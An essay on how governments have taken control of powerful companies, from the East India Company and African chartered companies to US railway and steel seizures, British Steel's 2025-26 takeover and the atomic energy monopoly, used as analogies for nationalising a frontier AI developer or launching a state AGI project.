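The company survived as a legal body that received its dividend. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, the Commons resolved in March 1873 to use the power reserved in 1833 to redeem the dividend on or after 30 April 1874. Parliament then passed the *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873*. That December The Gazette, the official newspaper, printed an offer to shareholders of £200 of Indian government stock at 4 per cent for every £100 they held. This stock would pay £8 a year instead of £10.50. The company dissolved in 1874.

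### The intervals and the reasons for delay

| Interval | Start and end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From gaining the power to binding oversight | Grant of Bengal's revenues, 1765, to the Regulating Act, 1773 | 8 years |
| From binding oversight to final say | Regulating Act to Pitt's India Act, 1784 | 11 years |
| From final say to transfer | Pitt's India Act to the act of 1858 | 74 years |
| From crisis to transfer | Rebellion, May 1857, to the act of August 1858 | About 15 months |

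The first interval would shrink to two years if the financial controls of 1767 counted as oversight of the company's rule. The date when ministers gained the final say is more debatable. If the final say includes choosing officials, ministers acquired it only gradually, through the power to approve senior appointments from 1813 and the reforms of 1853, five years before the transfer.

Parliament could act quickly when it had to. The Regulating Act became law about ten months after the company's chairman asked Lord North for help. Pitt's India Act came 22 months after the company refused to recall Hastings, despite a failed bill, a change of government and a general election in between. For most of the 85 years between the Regulating Act and the takeover, Parliament was waiting for the next crisis or charter renewal.

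The earlier statutes made the 1858 act easier to pass and carry out. *India Act, 1858*, an article in the encyclopedia Banglapedia, says the change "was not difficult" because Parliament had been taking power from the company since the 1770s and had left it with little by 1853. The act supports this reading, since much of it moves existing powers and staff to a new head.

The charter's fixed terms explain some of the delay. They gave ministers a reason to leave difficult questions until the next renewal, although Parliament could still intervene between renewals, as it did in 1784 and 1788. Ilbert finds little important legislation on India between 1813 and 1833, or between 1833 and 1853. By the time of the rebellion, the company no longer had a fixed term. Another 20-year renewal in 1853 would have given it a claim to govern until the 1870s.

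Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act* reports that members of Parliament with large financial stakes in the company influenced North in 1773. They could not stop his two acts, which passed by enormous majorities, but their influence is probably one reason he let the company keep its territories and most of its appointments.

Ministers also had a financial reason for caution. Nick Robins, a historian of the company whom Srivastava quotes, thinks that North left the trading monopoly alone because it was the main means of bringing Indian revenue to Britain. The returns were often disappointing. The company could not keep up its payments of £400,000 a year, and Parliament had to extend the deadlines for a further payment it imposed in 1781. Ministers still included a state share of any future surplus in the charter renewals of 1793 and 1813.

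The fear of patronage lasted longest. People of very different politics could agree that whichever party controlled India's offices might never lose power at home. This fear helped to defeat Fox's bill in 1783 and led the younger Pitt to leave appointments to the directors. In 1853, Britain opened most civil appointments to competition, which took them away from the directors without giving them to ministers. By 1858, when the Crown took over the government of India, the strongest argument against Fox's bill had therefore lost much of its force. A government that tried to take over a frontier AI developer could meet a similar objection, because opponents would worry about what the party in office might do with the models.

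## Chartered companies in Africa, 1885 to 1924

In the 1880s Germany and Britain began chartering companies to rule territory again, less than 30 years after Parliament had taken India from the East India Company. Of four such companies in Africa, three lost their powers of government within 14 years, while the fourth kept them for 34.

| Company | Charter | End of company rule | Length of rule | Main compensation |
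|---|---|---|---|---|
| German East Africa Company | February 1885 | 1 January 1891 | Just under 6 years | Land, mining and banking privileges, and about 6 million marks to invest in the colony |
| Imperial British East Africa Company | 3 September 1888 | Mid-1895 | Just under 7 years | £250,000 |
| Royal Niger Company | 10 July 1886 | 28 December 1899 | 13 years 5 months | £865,000, including £300,000 to pay off a debt |
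| British South Africa Company | 29 October 1889 | 1 October 1923 (Southern Rhodesia), 1 April 1924 (Northern Rhodesia) | About 34 years | £3.75 million and the cancellation of a war debt |

### Two companies short of money

The German company grew out of a society for colonisation that Carl Peters and others founded in Berlin in 1884. After Peters collected treaties on the East African mainland, the imperial government granted a letter of protection, the German equivalent of a charter. *Die Deutsch-Ostafrikanische Gesellschaft* (Kurtze, 1913), a history based on the company's files, puts its liquid funds at about 700,000 marks at the end of 1887. The company's recorded costs for 1888 were 423,000 marks.

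The German East Africa Company could get the income it needed from customs duties on the neighbouring coast. Kurtze's *Die Wirtschaftstätigkeit der Deutsch-Ostafrikanischen Gesellschaft in den Jahren 1887-91* (1913) estimates that these duties came to about a million rupees a year, enough to make the company permanently profitable. The coast belonged to the Sultan of Zanzibar, but in April 1888 the company obtained the right to administer it by treaty. Within months the people of the coast revolted. The City of Freiburg's *German East Africa* describes the revolt as a reaction to the company's expansion. German forces had put down the revolt by 1890.

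Bismarck, the German chancellor, had sent those forces under Hermann Wissmann, who took over all the company's duties on the coast except collecting customs. In October 1888 the company's representative in Zanzibar, Consul Vohsen, had already suggested that the empire make the coast its own colony, and the company sounded out the government again the following year. One of its board members later told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that the company had given up its rights with "patriotic resignation", but Kurtze points out that the company had proposed the idea itself.

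Germany then had to buy out the Sultan. Britain agreed in July 1890 to help persuade him, and the two governments settled on a price of 4 million marks, due in London by 1 January 1891. Bismarck's successor, Leo von Caprivi, had no time to get the money from the Reichstag and could not be sure it would agree, so he had the company borrow the money. Under a treaty of 20 November 1890, the company raised 10.556 million marks, and the empire promised to service the loan with 600,000 marks a year from the colony's customs. After paying the Sultan, the company had to spend most of the remainder on lasting investments in the colony, an arrangement Kurtze calls a magnificent gift. It also received the sole right to claim unowned land, a 5 per cent levy on minerals, and the right to issue banknotes and coins.

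The Imperial British East Africa Company ruled farther north and received much harsher terms. On 27 March 1895, its shareholders voted to surrender the charter and nearly all their property for £250,000, of which Zanzibar would pay £200,000 and Parliament £50,000. The Spectator wrote that the government had used its legal powers "with some roughness" because it dreaded setting a precedent for other companies. The directors complained that they had spent the company's money at the government's request.

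The company had little to bargain with. Its charter, printed in The Gazette, required it to follow the Secretary of State's directions if he objected to its actions. The charter also barred it from transferring its grants and treaties without his consent, so the government could block a sale to any other buyer. British ministers legally had the final say over the company from the day they chartered it, whereas they did not gain that power over the East India Company until 1784.

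The shareholders wanted the takeover to go faster. In May 1895, according to Hansard, an MP asked when the government would relieve investors who were "already seriously impoverished". Sir Edward Grey replied for the Foreign Office that nothing could happen until Parliament had voted its £50,000. Hansard also records that the Commons agreed to the money on 14 June, as part of a grant of up to £80,000. nTZ's *IBEAC*, quoting a historical dictionary of Tanzania, dates the buy-out to December 1894, but that cannot be right because Parliament had not yet voted the money.

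### The Royal Niger Company

The Royal Niger Company, unlike the two East African companies, made money. According to Hansard, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the chancellor of the exchequer, told the Commons in 1899 that it had paid 6 per cent a year on capital of £500,000 since it received its charter. He put its territory at about half a million square miles, with an estimated 30 million people. The company levied customs duties, held some 300 treaties and had conquered the rulers of Nupe and Ilorin.

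Accounts differ on why the Royal Niger Company lost its charter. The people of Brass, in a neighbouring British protectorate, had traded freely with the interior until the company's customs posts obstructed them, and they rose against it. Africa Is Country's *Who sold Nigeria to the British for £865k in 1899?* (2014) argues that the company lost its charter because the fighting turned British opinion against it. Hicks Beach acknowledged the rising and complaints from British and French traders about the company's regulations, but called rivalry with France "the real ground" for revoking the charter.

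He had a motive to play down misrule, since he was asking Parliament to pay the company generously. But the timing supports him. According to *Europe and Africa*, a history of colonial rule, Lord Salisbury wrote to the Treasury on 15 June 1899 to ask for help in relieving the company of its political powers. This was less than three months after the second of two treaties that settled matters with France. The king of Brass, whom Britain had outlawed after the rising, had already died in exile by then.

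The company's officers naturally thought first of its trade, and a quarrel between them and French officers might have drawn Britain into a war. The government therefore handled frontier matters itself and sent its own West African Frontier Force. That left two administrations in the same territory, one to deal with the French and one to deal with the Africans. Hicks Beach gave the waste and friction of this arrangement as the main reason for ending company rule.

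After that, revocation took little more than six months. The company agreed terms on 30 June, and The London Gazette announced that the Queen had revoked the charter on 28 December. The government did not have to prove misconduct, because the charter, as printed in The Gazette, allowed the Crown in Council to revoke it whenever it found this expedient.

The £865,000 had four parts:

- £300,000 to redeem the territory's debt;
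- £300,000 for what the company had spent on administration beyond its customs revenue;
- £150,000 for land, mineral rights and disruption to its business;
- £115,000 for buildings, boats and war material.

The company also got half of any mineral royalties from part of northern Nigeria for 99 years, and it continued to trade. Opponents in the Commons called the company's administrative deficit "bogus". One of them noted, according to Hansard, that its £10 shares had risen from £10 in 1897 to between £19 and £21 in 1899, and blamed the compensation talks.

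Hicks Beach said that "all the responsibility rested upon us throughout" and that the government was only acquiring the power to discharge it properly. No minister could have said that about Bengal in 1765. By 1899 the British government already saw ruling as its own job, and it had chartered the company to do that job cheaply.

### Why the British South Africa Company lasted

Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company received its charter in October 1889, according to Time's *Foreign News*. *The British South Africa Company*, on the local history site ZimFieldGuide, gives December. The charter ran for 25 years at first, and the government later extended it by ten. The company began governing Mashonaland in 1890 and, after invading Matabeleland in 1893, ruled all of what is now Zimbabwe. It also ruled Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia.

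The cost of removing the British South Africa Company was one reason for the delay. Hansard records that in 1899 an opponent of the Niger payment warned that the company would claim its own administrative losses on the same principle, and that the precedent might eventually cost Britain £10 million. It was also unclear who owned the unsold land in Southern Rhodesia. The Privy Council, the empire's highest court of appeal, spent four years on the question, and Earl Buxton, a former high commissioner in South Africa, complained that its judgment left the answer obscure. *Europe and Africa* reports that a commission under Lord Cave then found that the company would have been owed £4,435,000 if its rule there had ended in March 1918. The commission did not say who should pay.

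Southern Rhodesia also had white settlers with elected representatives, and these settlers had some reason to tolerate the company. Buxton said the administration had always had their full confidence, despite some grievances. Machingaidze, in *Company rule and agricultural development*, argues that Adam Smith's charges against monopoly companies largely do not hold for these settlers. The charges fit Northern Rhodesia better, because the company long treated it as a source of labour for the south.

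By the early 1920s, according to EBSCO's *Great Britain Grants Self-Government to Southern Rhodesia*, company rule in Southern Rhodesia no longer satisfied either the company or the settlers. In the 1920 election, the party that wanted self-government won 11 of the 13 elected seats. Voters confirmed that choice in October 1922 by rejecting union with South Africa. Southern Rhodesia therefore passed to a government that the settlers elected, and only Northern Rhodesia came under direct British administration.

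Under the settlement, set out in Hansard, Britain paid the company £3.75 million and recovered £2 million of it from Southern Rhodesia's new government. Britain also dropped its claim to the £1.95 million it had advanced for the company's war spending, and promised the company half the net revenue from unsold land in Northern Rhodesia for 40 years. The company kept its mineral rights. Buxton said in the Lords debate that the company had been "cut to the bone". Yet the cash and the cancelled advances together exceeded the Cave award, although ministers had never determined how much of the advances they could have reclaimed.

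The company outlasted the others mainly because removing it meant settling a land dispute, finding several million pounds and waiting for the settlers to choose a successor. The First World War, in which its forces fought against German East Africa, probably added to the delay. The company's size probably helped it too, since its capital before the settlement was nearly £8.8 million, more than 17 times that of the Niger Company.

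### Phillips and Sharman on the decline of company-states

*Outsourcing Empire* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman, gives three general causes of decline, which Krause quotes in a review as "intensifying geopolitical competition, ideological delegitimation, and functional redundancy".

As Connections summarises the argument, the English East India Company's struggle with France forced it to build up an army and take territory. The expense made the company depend on Parliament for money, which led to parliamentary oversight from 1773. Meanwhile, political economists drew a sharper line between government and the market, which made a company that both traded and ruled look illegitimate. The Independent Institute's review adds that a new body of international law, written by and for states, left no room for the private bargains that companies had struck with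 local rulers.

Chartered companies became redundant because states grew. Linda Colley writes in the London Review of Books that eighteenth-century warfare left European governments with stronger armies, navies and administrations, and less patience for companies that had their own.

Phillips and Sharman think the nineteenth-century revival was brief because governments wanted investors to pay for empire but would not share the rights of war, rule and diplomacy with them. This explanation fits the charters, with their clauses about directions and revocation, better than it fits what the companies did. Krause's review even calls the revived companies private businesses without sovereign rights, but the Niger Company fought wars, made treaties and collected taxes. The British government let it use these powers on Africans but not in dealings with France. Hicks Beach thought a chartered company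 might well be the best means of dealing with the local population, though "not the proper instrument" for dealing with European neighbours.

The South Africa Company is the hardest of the four for the theory to explain. It governed for more than 20 years after the Niger Company had stopped, and *Sovereign Corporations*, a review essay, calls its career the most prominent episode of the revival. *The company-state and sovereignty*, by the Edinburgh research project Whites Writing Whiteness, says that the book does not examine southern Africa in depth and that company rule took very different forms. Krause objects to the book's reliance on other historians' work, and Connections finds its treatment of the lesser companies haphazard.

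Colley makes the most relevant criticism here, that the importance Phillips and Sharman claim for company-states is in tension with their own evidence of "just how puny and ephemeral" many of them were. Six in ten of the men the Royal African Company sent to Africa in the seventeenth century died in their first year. Bismarck's companies never had enough money, and the one in New Guinea lasted only from 1885 to 1899. German naval officers refused to salute its head, a former vice-admiral, because he worked for a private company. If a company was failing from the start, there is little need to explain its collapse by changing ideas about sovereignty.

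The African cases are weak evidence that a state could absorb a strong company in 6 to 14 years. Both East African companies lacked the money to govern, and the German one asked the state to step in. The Niger Company was profitable but could not hold its frontier against France without British troops. It was also cheap to buy, and the government did not expect British taxpayers to bear most of the £865,000 cost, which it made a debt of the Nigerian territories. In the other three cases, too, the colony or a neighbouring ruler paid a large part of the cost. A government buying a frontier AI developer could not pass the cost on to a colony.

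## Emergency takeovers of railways and steelworks

In a matter of days, governments have taken control of businesses far larger than the African chartered companies. President Woodrow Wilson took over the US railways in 1917, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952, and the British government took control of British Steel in 2025. All of these businesses were still operating, but each government feared that production or transport was about to fail.

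### The US railways, 1917 to 1920

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, and its railways soon struggled with the traffic. Hundreds of companies ran them. Their executives set up a board to coordinate trains voluntarily, but each company wanted to protect its own revenue, and antitrust law made them wary of pooling it. Government agencies marked so many shipments as urgent that the label became useless. By the end of the year, loaded freight cars were backed up outside the Atlantic ports while shippers inland could not get empty ones. In December the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had regulated the railways since 1887, told Congress that the railways needed to run as a single system.

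Wilson signed a proclamation on 26 December 1917 and took possession of the railways at noon on 28 December. He did not have to ask Congress for the power, because an army spending law of August 1916 already allowed the president, in time of war, to take control of any transport system and use it for troops, war material and other emergency needs. Congress had passed that law while the country was still at peace.

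The proclamation made William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, director general of the railways. It also required the companies' directors, officers and employees to carry on as usual until he ordered otherwise, so the same people kept running the trains. McAdoo could now send freight by the shortest route regardless of which company lost the business, share terminals and cut duplicate passenger services. The company presidents were answering both to him and to their shareholders, so in May 1918 he relieved them of their control over operations and appointed federal managers, most of them experienced officers of the same railways.

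Congress settled the details of compensation 12 weeks after the takeover, in the Federal Control Act of 21 March 1918. The act guaranteed each company its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917. A company that thought this unfair could take its case to the Court of Claims. The act also created a fund of $500 million for running costs and new equipment.

The guarantee came to roughly $900 million a year, and the railways did not earn enough to cover it. McAdoo raised wages substantially and freight rates by about a quarter, but costs rose faster than revenue. The government lost a little over $1 billion in all.

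Congress had described the Federal Control Act as emergency legislation that did not prejudge future policy on ownership, and had limited federal control to 21 months after the ratification of peace. McAdoo asked for a five-year extension so that the government could test unified operation in peacetime. The railway unions wanted the government to buy the lines. Congress rejected both proposals, and the companies got their railways back on 1 March 1920, after 26 months of federal control.

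The railway companies had less freedom than in 1917, because the Transportation Act of 1920 gave the Interstate Commerce Commission power over minimum rates, new share issues, and the building and closing of lines. The federal government gave up the final say but kept binding oversight, which was now stronger than it had been in 1917.

### Truman and the steel mills, 1952

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on wages, and the union called a strike for 9 April 1952. Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops, so on the evening of 8 April he ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most US steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to remain as operating managers for the United States, and the workers stayed on the job.

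Truman acted as quickly as Wilson had, but without a statute to rely on. His lawyers argued that the president's general constitutional powers, including his role as commander in chief, were enough in an emergency. The companies sued at once. A federal judge ruled against the government on 29 April, and an appeals court suspended his order the next day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May and, until it ruled, barred the government from changing the workers' terms unless the companies and the union agreed. Truman therefore held the mills but could not impose a settlement of the dispute that had led him to seize them.

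On 2 June the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a president's power must come from either an act of Congress or the Constitution. No act authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected giving the government such a power when it rewrote labour law in 1947. Black also held that the president's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take private property at home to keep production going, because that decision belonged to lawmakers.

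Lawyers now rely more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result but thought that a president's power varied with what Congress had done. He divided cases into three categories:

- If the president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress, his power is at its greatest. A court could then reject the action only if the federal government as a whole lacked the power.
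- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president can rely only on his own independent powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on abstract legal theory.
- If the president acts against the express or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He has only his own constitutional powers, minus whatever powers Congress has over the matter.

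Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had set procedures for the government to take over plants or requisition property, including one in the Defense Production Act of 1950, and Truman had not followed them. Wilson's seizure of the railways would belong in the first category.

A president who wanted to seize a frontier AI developer would therefore have to show that Congress had authorised the seizure, or at least not ruled it out. The categories leave room for argument, because judges have to infer what Congress meant from laws written for other purposes. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the suspension of legal claims against Iran although no statute specifically allowed it, partly because Congress had long tolerated similar settlements. A president who could cite a loosely related statute might do better than Truman.

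Truman gave the mills back on the day of the ruling, and more than half a million steelworkers went on strike for 53 days. He asked Congress for authority to seize the mills again, but Congress refused.

The steel companies lost control of their mills for 55 days and got them back much as they had been. A court might find it harder to undo the seizure of an AI developer. In 55 days, officials could copy the model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and an order to return the company would not by itself erase what officials had learned from the weights.

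### British Steel, 2025 to 2026

British Steel's works at Scunthorpe have the last two working blast furnaces in the United Kingdom. The Chinese group Jingye bought the company out of insolvency in 2020, and from January 2023 it negotiated with the government over public money to replace the furnaces with electric ones. On 25 March 2025 Jingye rejected a final offer of £500 million. It said it was losing £700,000 a day and began consulting the workforce on closing the furnaces.

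The government did not initially plan to intervene. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026), officials advised ministers on 28 March 2025 to let the company close the blast furnaces. The business department told the auditors that it then had no budget or legal power to intervene. Three days later, it learned that orders for raw materials were being cancelled and cargoes diverted. A blast furnace that runs out of material and cools is very expensive to restart, so ministers had only days to decide. They offered to buy the materials themselves, but could not reach an agreement with Jingye, British Steel's owner.

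On Saturday 12 April, Parliament returned from its Easter break and passed an emergency law in one day. Jingye later said in a statement carried by AAP that the law had taken six hours to pass.

The UK's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets the business secretary give directions to a steel company in England if its equipment has gone out of use or is at risk of doing so, and if keeping it in use is in the public interest. The directions can require the company to sign contracts, appoint officers, make payments or refrain from starting insolvency proceedings. If the company disobeys, or the minister thinks it might, he can do anything with the equipment that the company could do, and his officials can enter the site by force. Disobeying a direction without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Ministers may pay compensation but do not have to,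 and they can reclaim their expenses from the company or its parent group.

These powers had a narrow purpose, the "continued and safe use" of the equipment. Jingye still owned all the shares, but in practice it lost control of the company that day. Officials and advisers from the accountancy firm EY were on site by the evening. According to the National Audit Office, the government barred Jingye's representatives from the premises and blocked their access to the company's accounts. British Steel appointed an interim chief executive two days later, and most of the workforce carried on as before. A shipment of raw materials reached the nearby port on 15 April, but by 25 April the works were within a day of falling below the minimum stock of iron ore pellets.

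Before a department spends public money, its most senior official normally has to be satisfied that the plan is feasible and good value. In this case there was no time to assess either, so the business secretary overrode the requirement with a formal instruction. The National Audit Office found that the department had intervened "without a clear exit strategy". By the end of January 2026 the department had issued 17 instructions to the company, but the company had missed its production target almost every week, partly because its equipment was old and had lacked investment.

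By then the intervention had cost £377 million. The Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026) puts the working capital alone at £555 million by 18 June, with spending continuing at £1.3 million a day. That daily rate is nearly twice the loss Jingye had reported, although spending and losses are not quite the same measure.

Ministers had presented their control as temporary. As the 2025 act went through Parliament, the industry minister said the government would repeal it as quickly as possible. In March 2026 the Department for Business and Trade (2026) still promised to end the directions once it found a solution, and hoped for private co-investment. The Irish Times' *Britain nationalises British Steel in bid to safeguard domestic steelmaking* (2026) reports that the government could not find a buyer. In May the government introduced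 a bill that would allow it to take ownership.

The UK's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* became law on 15 July, and the government owned British Steel by the next day. In Hansard's *British Steel* (2026), a minister apologised for bringing the transfer regulations into force before showing them to Parliament. He said the government had wanted to complete the acquisition outside working hours because it was commercially and diplomatically sensitive, and to avoid disrupting operations.

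Jingye's compensation is still undecided. The minister said that an independent valuer, due to be appointed in the autumn, would set the amount and that it "could be nil". Jingye says the government refused reasonable compensation on the grounds that the company had no value. According to Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026), Jingye has begun consultations under an investment treaty, so the dispute could continue for years after the takeover.

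### What made the takeovers fast, and what made them last

| | US railways | US steel mills | British Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Statute of 1916, already in force | None that the Supreme Court accepted | Statute passed the same day |
| People in charge | Existing managers under a federal director, then federal managers | Company presidents, under the commerce secretary | Interim executives under ministers' directions, with the owner shut out |
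| Compensation | Average income of three earlier years | No scheme in place before the ruling | Undecided, possibly nothing |
| Length of emergency control | 26 months | 55 days | 15 months |
| Outcome | Return to the owners, with tighter regulation | Return to the owners | State ownership |

All three governments could take control quickly because they left most of the workforce in place. Only Wilson and the British government had the legal authority to keep control, Wilson under an existing statute and the British under one passed in a day.

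That second method may be harder to copy in the United States. A British government with a majority in the Commons can usually pass an urgent bill, and no court can strike down the resulting act. Congress took 12 weeks to pass the Federal Control Act even during the First World War, and in 1952 it turned Truman down. A president facing an AI emergency would probably have to rely on existing statutes.

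The British government had also done some preparation before Parliament passed the emergency law in one day. The business department had been in talks with Jingye for more than two years and had considered emergency legislation in October 2024, according to the National Audit Office. Officials knew which materials the furnaces needed and which customers depended on them. This knowledge helped prepare them for the takeover, much as earlier supervision had prepared the Dutch and British states to take over their East India Companies.

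A state can take emergency control of a company without absorbing it. The US government had the final say over the railways for more than two years and then gave up that control. British ministers also meant to give up control of British Steel, but the company was losing money and no acceptable private owner came forward. Another steelmaker, Speciality Steel UK, was already in liquidation and also lacked an acceptable buyer. In September 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Government moves to acquire Speciality Steel UK* announced plans for public ownership after ministers decided they could not support the leading bid. An AI developer with willing investors would be more like the railways, whose owners wanted them back.

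A frontier AI company would differ from a railway or a steelworks in how much its value depends on particular employees. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at such a company to argue that AI developers lack the known recipe that steel mills have. A handful of researchers may keep a company at the frontier, many of them are already rich, and Californian law lets them join a competitor at will. In jhallard's invented scenario, the government forces a developer to change a model. Work slows, several senior researchers leave, investors lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

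The scenario assumes that only one company comes under pressure, so its researchers have somewhere better to go. Wilson took over the whole railway industry, and if a government did the same with AI, researchers would have fewer places to move to at home. They could still resign or go abroad, though, and if they did, a proclamation that everyone should carry on as usual would achieve much less.

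## The atomic energy monopoly and proposals for a state AGI project

In the cases so far, the state took control of a private business that was already running. The US government instead paid for the atomic energy industry from the start, owned the plants, and in 1946 made it illegal for almost anyone else to own one. Several writers expect or propose something similar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of cognitive work.

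### Building the industry, 1939 to 1945

Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939 that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Roosevelt set up a committee that October, but large-scale work began only after a British report of July 1941 concluded that a bomb was feasible. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official US Department of Energy history, describes what followed as a series of small commitments without any single decision behind them. By May 1942 scientists had four possible ways of making the material for a bomb. They could not tell which would work, so they recommended pursuing all four.

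The work now needed secrecy and very large factories, and the Army Corps of Engineers could provide both. On 13 August 1942 it created the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name. Colonel Leslie Groves took charge on 17 September. Within two days he had taken steps to obtain a site in Tennessee and secured a higher priority for scarce materials. On 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants, based on a report that itemised $500 million of spending. The project eventually cost more than $2 billion.

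Groves had private companies do much of the work. The Nuclear Museum lists Union Carbide, General Electric, Westinghouse, Chrysler and dozens of other firms among those he approached. The chemical company DuPont was reluctant because its managers thought mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was unlikely, and they pointed out that nobody knew whether a chain reaction would work. According to the Nuclear Museum, only a call from Roosevelt persuaded DuPont's president. Critics had called the company a war profiteer after the First World War, so it insisted on a fee of one dollar and gave all patents to the government.

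### The act of 1946

After the war, politicians and scientists argued over which part of the state should run the industry. In October 1945 President Truman backed a bill that would have given the armed forces a strong position on the governing commission. Many of the project's scientists objected to military control of peacetime research and to penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security violations. Truman withdrew his support, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill for a civilian commission. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

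The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. It gave the Commission a monopoly with several parts:

- The Commission owned every plant that could produce enough fissionable material for a bomb. Private firms could operate these plants under contract, subject to frequent inspection, but could not own them.
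- It also owned all fissionable material, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else it judged able to release large amounts of nuclear energy. Sixty days after the act took effect, possessing such material without its permission became a crime.
- Congress revoked patents on inventions useful only for producing the material or for making weapons. Anyone who made such an invention had to report it to the Commission.
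- Selling or transferring mined uranium required a licence, except in unimportant quantities.

The act also made secrecy the default. "Restricted data" covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. This applied no matter who had produced the information. A history published by the Federation of American Scientists calls the act the first US statute to set up a programme to restrict the spread of information, and the only one apart from its successor of 1954. The scientists who had protested against ten-year sentences got civilian control, but the act also allowed the death penalty for disclosing restricted data with intent to injure the United States.

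Congress could create such a sweeping monopoly because there was almost no private industry to object. It promised just compensation to anyone who owned fissionable material or a revoked patent, but few people did. The plants, weapons and contracts already belonged to the government, and the act moved them from the army to the Commission, so no company lost a profitable business. The English East India Company, by contrast, had shareholders in Parliament to defend it.

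### What the government gave back

The ban on private reactors lasted eight years. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to build and own reactors under licence, but section 52 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* still required the government to own nuclear fuel. Congress ended that requirement ten years later. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called it "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry".

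The government kept its regulatory powers. The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) specified that nothing in it reduced the Commission's authority over materials and plants. The US Code (2023) still provides for government control of nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others". In India, British ministers held the final say for 74 years before the Crown took over the territories. The US government started with both ownership and the final say over atomic energy, then gave up its exclusive ownership of the fuel after 18 years but kept the final say.

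### Aschenbrenner's forecast

On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays on the future of AI. The essay *IV. The Project* predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a description of what will happen, whether or not anyone wants it.

He expects the change to come suddenly. First, AI systems improve so much that leading scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close. Frightening demonstrations follow, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself. Officials might also be shocked to discover Chinese spies in the leading companies. Around 2026 or 2027 officials become alarmed, and soon afterwards the companies merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort. Congress appropriates trillions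 of dollars for chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

A state AGI project need not involve nationalization. Aschenbrenner thinks the companies' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or that the government might form a joint venture with AI developers and the cloud companies that own their data centres. He acknowledges that this would give private firms an unusually large role in a technology he compares with weapons of mass destruction. Private firms may make parts for nuclear weapons, but they never possess a finished one.

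His reasons concern superintelligence, AI much more capable than any human, which he expects to follow AGI quickly and decide military conflicts. He thinks no company could protect such a system from a determined foreign state, and no chief executive should command it. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that, without better security, American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He also doubts that ordinary regulation could move fast enough. If AI systems began to automate AI research, officials might have only days to decide whether to delay a training run, while safety results were ambiguous and a rival was reportedly catching up.

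Aschenbrenner's main evidence that governments can move this fast is the Covid pandemic. In March 2020 American officials went from complacency to closing much of the country within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. This shows that a frightened government can spend quickly, but it is weaker evidence that one can quickly take charge of a technically difficult industry, because most of the money went to people and firms that continued to run their own affairs.

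In December 2026 the forecast still had up to two years to run, and some of its early signs had appeared. The hacking ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos from general release was roughly the kind of demonstration Aschenbrenner had in mind. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not merged. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, reports that in February the government even designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts.

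The forecast is also vague enough to be hard to refute. If a relationship like Boeing's with the Pentagon counts as a government project, a few large defence contracts might fulfil it. The merger and the secure site are more specific, but both look unlikely by the end of 2028 without a severe shock. The rival forecast of soft nationalization, in which government control grows through many separate measures, requires neither. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) argued that the case for the forecast's premise, AGI by 2027, rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

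### How a government might centralise AI development

In late 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the government could carry out such a project and what might make it less dangerous, but takes no position on whether it would be wise.

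Hastings-Woodhouse describes a legal route using the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the president put government orders first. The president would require AI companies to accept contracts necessary for national defence. He would then use his power over the distribution of materials, services and facilities to direct computing resources to the government's project. If the project took enough of these resources, no company outside it could train a frontier model. Shareholders would still own the companies, but the effect could be close to nationalization.

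Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but that people dispute whether it is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Unlike Truman in the steel case, the president could cite a statute, but a court might still doubt that Congress meant the power to allocate supplies to let him shut down a whole industry's most important work.

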